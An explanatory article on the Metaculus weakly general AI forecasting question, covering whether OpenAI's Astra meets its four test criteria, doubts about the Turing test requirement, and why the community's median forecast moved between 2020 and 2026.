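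The premise about earlier models is well supported for two of the tests, but the other two premises are much weaker. There is no public record of which rooms Astra entered, and Metaculus administrators have said they expect the Turing test to use informed judges, whom GPT-4.5 did not face. Both doubts would have to be settled in Astra's favour, and Astra would also have to be as convincing in conversation as GPT-4.5.

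OpenAI could strengthen the case without running any tests, because Metaculus can accept a confident and credible assurance from a system's developers. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, came fairly close to giving one after the launch. According to AGI Society, he described the launch as the start of "the AGI era" and said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived". Neither defined AGI. Huang did not develop Astra, and Brockman's remark is not an assurance that Astra can explore 24 rooms or fool informed judges.

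If Metaculus accepted Astra, the question would probably resolve to September 2026, when OpenAI announced the model. That would surprise most forecasters, who in June 2026 put the chance of a date before 11 November 2026 at only 25%. It is unclear whether Metaculus staff have commented on Astra, and nobody seems to have reported a resolution by early December.

### The missing Turing test

Others would say the question is still open even if Astra did visit every room. The forum user hold_my_fish argued in a 2023 essay, *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, that the Turing test is the hardest of the four because it is the only adversarial one. A judge, unlike a dataset or a video game, can adapt to a system's weaknesses.

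The essay's author thought a suitably fine-tuned GPT-4 might be indistinguishable from a person on the fixed questions of the 2018 selection round, but that the final was much harder because it allowed follow-up questions. When he played the online game "Human or Not", he found that even an inexperienced judge could usually identify a bot within two minutes.

That last observation is out of date. Judges have since failed to reliably identify GPT-5 in 15 minutes, so the gap is smaller than it was in 2023. The argument about follow-up questions still holds, because most judges in the recent experiments made small talk instead of looking for weaknesses.

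Forum users have also suggested that judges could easily identify a chatbot by asking it how to make a chemical weapon and seeing whether it responds with a lecture. A refusal alone proves little, because most people could not answer and many would object to being asked. The tone of the refusal is more revealing, but a prompt can probably change it. Some existing version of the system still has to be able to pass. If a developer's safety training made every available version of a model respond in the same recognisable way, the model would not qualify, even if the developer could easily have built a version that responded differently.

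Astra or an earlier model may already be able to pass a suitable test that nobody has run. But Metaculus needs evidence to resolve the question, and the current evidence comes from judges who were probably easier to fool than the administrators intended.

### Is the question badly posed?

A fourth group of critics cares less about whether a system has passed, because they think the resolution date will be weak evidence about general intelligence. They argue that the four tests consist of short tasks, so a system could pass them all and still be unable to manage a weeks-long project. The question could also resolve long after much more powerful systems had appeared, because nobody had run an old test on them.

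One forum user doubted that people were forecasting the criteria at all, and suspected that some entered their own idea of when AGI would arrive. The question's page partly supports this. In October 2025 Metaculus displayed five "key factors", which users suggest as reasons for the date to come earlier or later, and none of them mentioned pronouns, the SAT, Montezuma's Revenge or the Turing test. They included a war over Taiwan, an AI enrolling at an art school in Vienna (apparently a joke), delays in connecting data centres to the power grid, and export controls on chips.

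The date can also affect other forecasts. The same page linked to a question about how many months will pass between the first weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI, for which 332 forecasters gave a median of 32.8 months. Counting from September 2026 gives mid-2029, while counting from June 2028 gives early 2031. The dispute over which rooms Astra entered could therefore move the implied date of superintelligence by nearly two years without any change in the technology. Forecasters could revise the gap once they knew which system had counted as the first weak AGI.

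Other sets of tests avoid part of this problem. AGI Society describes a list of ten very different tasks by Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, who would count success on at least eight as strong evidence of generality, so one neglected or outdated task cannot delay the result. The Metaculus question requires all four tests, so its date depends on whichever test a system passes last.

The critics are right that the question is a poor measure of general intelligence, but it can still have an answer, because someone either has or hasn't built a system that meets the four criteria. If Metaculus decided the remaining ambiguities made this impossible to determine, it could resolve the question as ambiguous, as it did with the question about the Loebner silver medal. That question depended on a prize nobody was awarding any more, whereas anyone could still organise a test of the same type.

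### From 2050 to 2025, and back to 2028

The median community prediction has moved by decades since the question opened. It was around 2050 in early 2020. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reports that it moved from October 2042 to January 2026 in the year before the article appeared. The article was published no later than 18 July 2023, when Lifeboat (2023) reposted it, so the October 2042 figure probably dates from the first half of 2022.

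The forecast had finished falling by March 2023. On 24 March, ten days after the release of GPT-4, Leong (2023) gave it as "a little over two years" in *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*. He wondered whether this was the fire alarm that some people had said would never sound for AGI.

| When | Median forecast | Time remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | About 2050 | About 30 years |
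| Probably early 2022 | October 2042 | About 20 years |
| March 2023 | About mid-2025 | A little over 2 years |
| By July 2023 | January 2026 | At least 2½ years |
| July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | About 21 months |
| August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | About 20 months |
| October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | About 24 months |
| June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | About 24 months |

ChatGPT probably did not cause most of the fall in the forecast. Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Mollick cited the researcher Stefan Schubert's observation that forecasters now expected weak AGI later than they had before ChatGPT. The median was then between October 2027 and June 2028. If Schubert was right, the median was already earlier than that when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so most of the fall from 2042 would have happened in the months before the release.

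Gato, which appeared during that period, is a plausible cause because it combined conversation and Atari games in one network, as the question requires. Forum users have also suggested chain-of-thought prompting, in which a language model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The technique attracted wide attention in early 2022 and greatly improved results in mathematics. Both explanations are only reasonable guesses, because forecasters do not have to give their reasons.

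The forecast can also move quickly because recent predictions count for more. Users have a rule of thumb that the median can change substantially after a number of new predictions equal to the square root of the number of forecasters, or about 41 when there are 1,700 forecasters. A sharp move may therefore reflect a few dozen active users, while most of the others have not looked at the question for months.

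### Why the date moved later while models improved

The median forecast on Metaculus was 19 April 2027 in August 2025. By June 2026 it had moved about 14 months later, to 23 June 2028, although models had improved a great deal in between. Metaculus does not seem to have published an explanation.

Part of the move is arithmetic. Suppose a forecaster thinks the event is equally likely at any time from 2025 to 2028, so the median is the end of 2026. If 2025 passes without it, the same forecaster should spread the probability over the remaining three years, which moves the median to the middle of 2027 even though the forecaster has not become more pessimistic about AI.

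This effect was large because forecasters had given early dates a good chance. Metaculus had the lower quartile at 28 December 2025 in July 2025 and at 9 January 2026 in August. Both dates passed without a resolution. If the August forecasters had only ruled out the dates that had passed by June 2026, their median would have moved to about the first half of 2029, which is later than the actual median. Some users probably left old forecasts in place, which would have weakened the effect, but the passage of time more than explains the move.

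The timing of the move suggests that something else also happened in the autumn of 2025. The median forecast date slipped by six months between August and October, a period of only about two months. It slipped by another eight months over the eight months to June 2026, so the forecast stayed about two years away.

The autumn change came soon after the release of GPT-5. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025), Ryan Greenblatt wrote that AGI before 2029 now seemed much less likely. He thought progress in 2025 had been somewhat faster than the historical rate but slower than he had considered possible. An expert quoted in Briefly's *Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* said many others had lengthened their timelines as they realised how "jagged" AI is, meaning very good at some tasks and surprisingly bad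 at others.

These documented changes of mind concern much more capable AI than the weakly general kind. Nobody has shown that users of this question were reacting to the same things. Jaggedness would matter here, because a single weak point can keep a system from passing all four tests.

After October, the forecast date for weakly general AI moved eight months later, while the date for the stronger Metaculus question moved earlier, from June 2033 to February 2033. General pessimism about AI is a poor explanation, because both dates should then have moved later. A change in the criteria cannot explain the difference either, since the only known change, the removal of the limit on SAT exams in the training data, made the weakly general AI question easier to satisfy.

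Forecasters may instead have concluded that nobody was going to run the tests. Victor Li, who created the online market on weak AGI by the end of 2025, bet for a similar reason. He basically expected AI to be weakly general by the deadline, but bet against it because he doubted that industry experts would recognise it. A Metaculus user who thought the same way would choose a later date, or expect the question to stay open for years, even if they believed a suitable model already existed.
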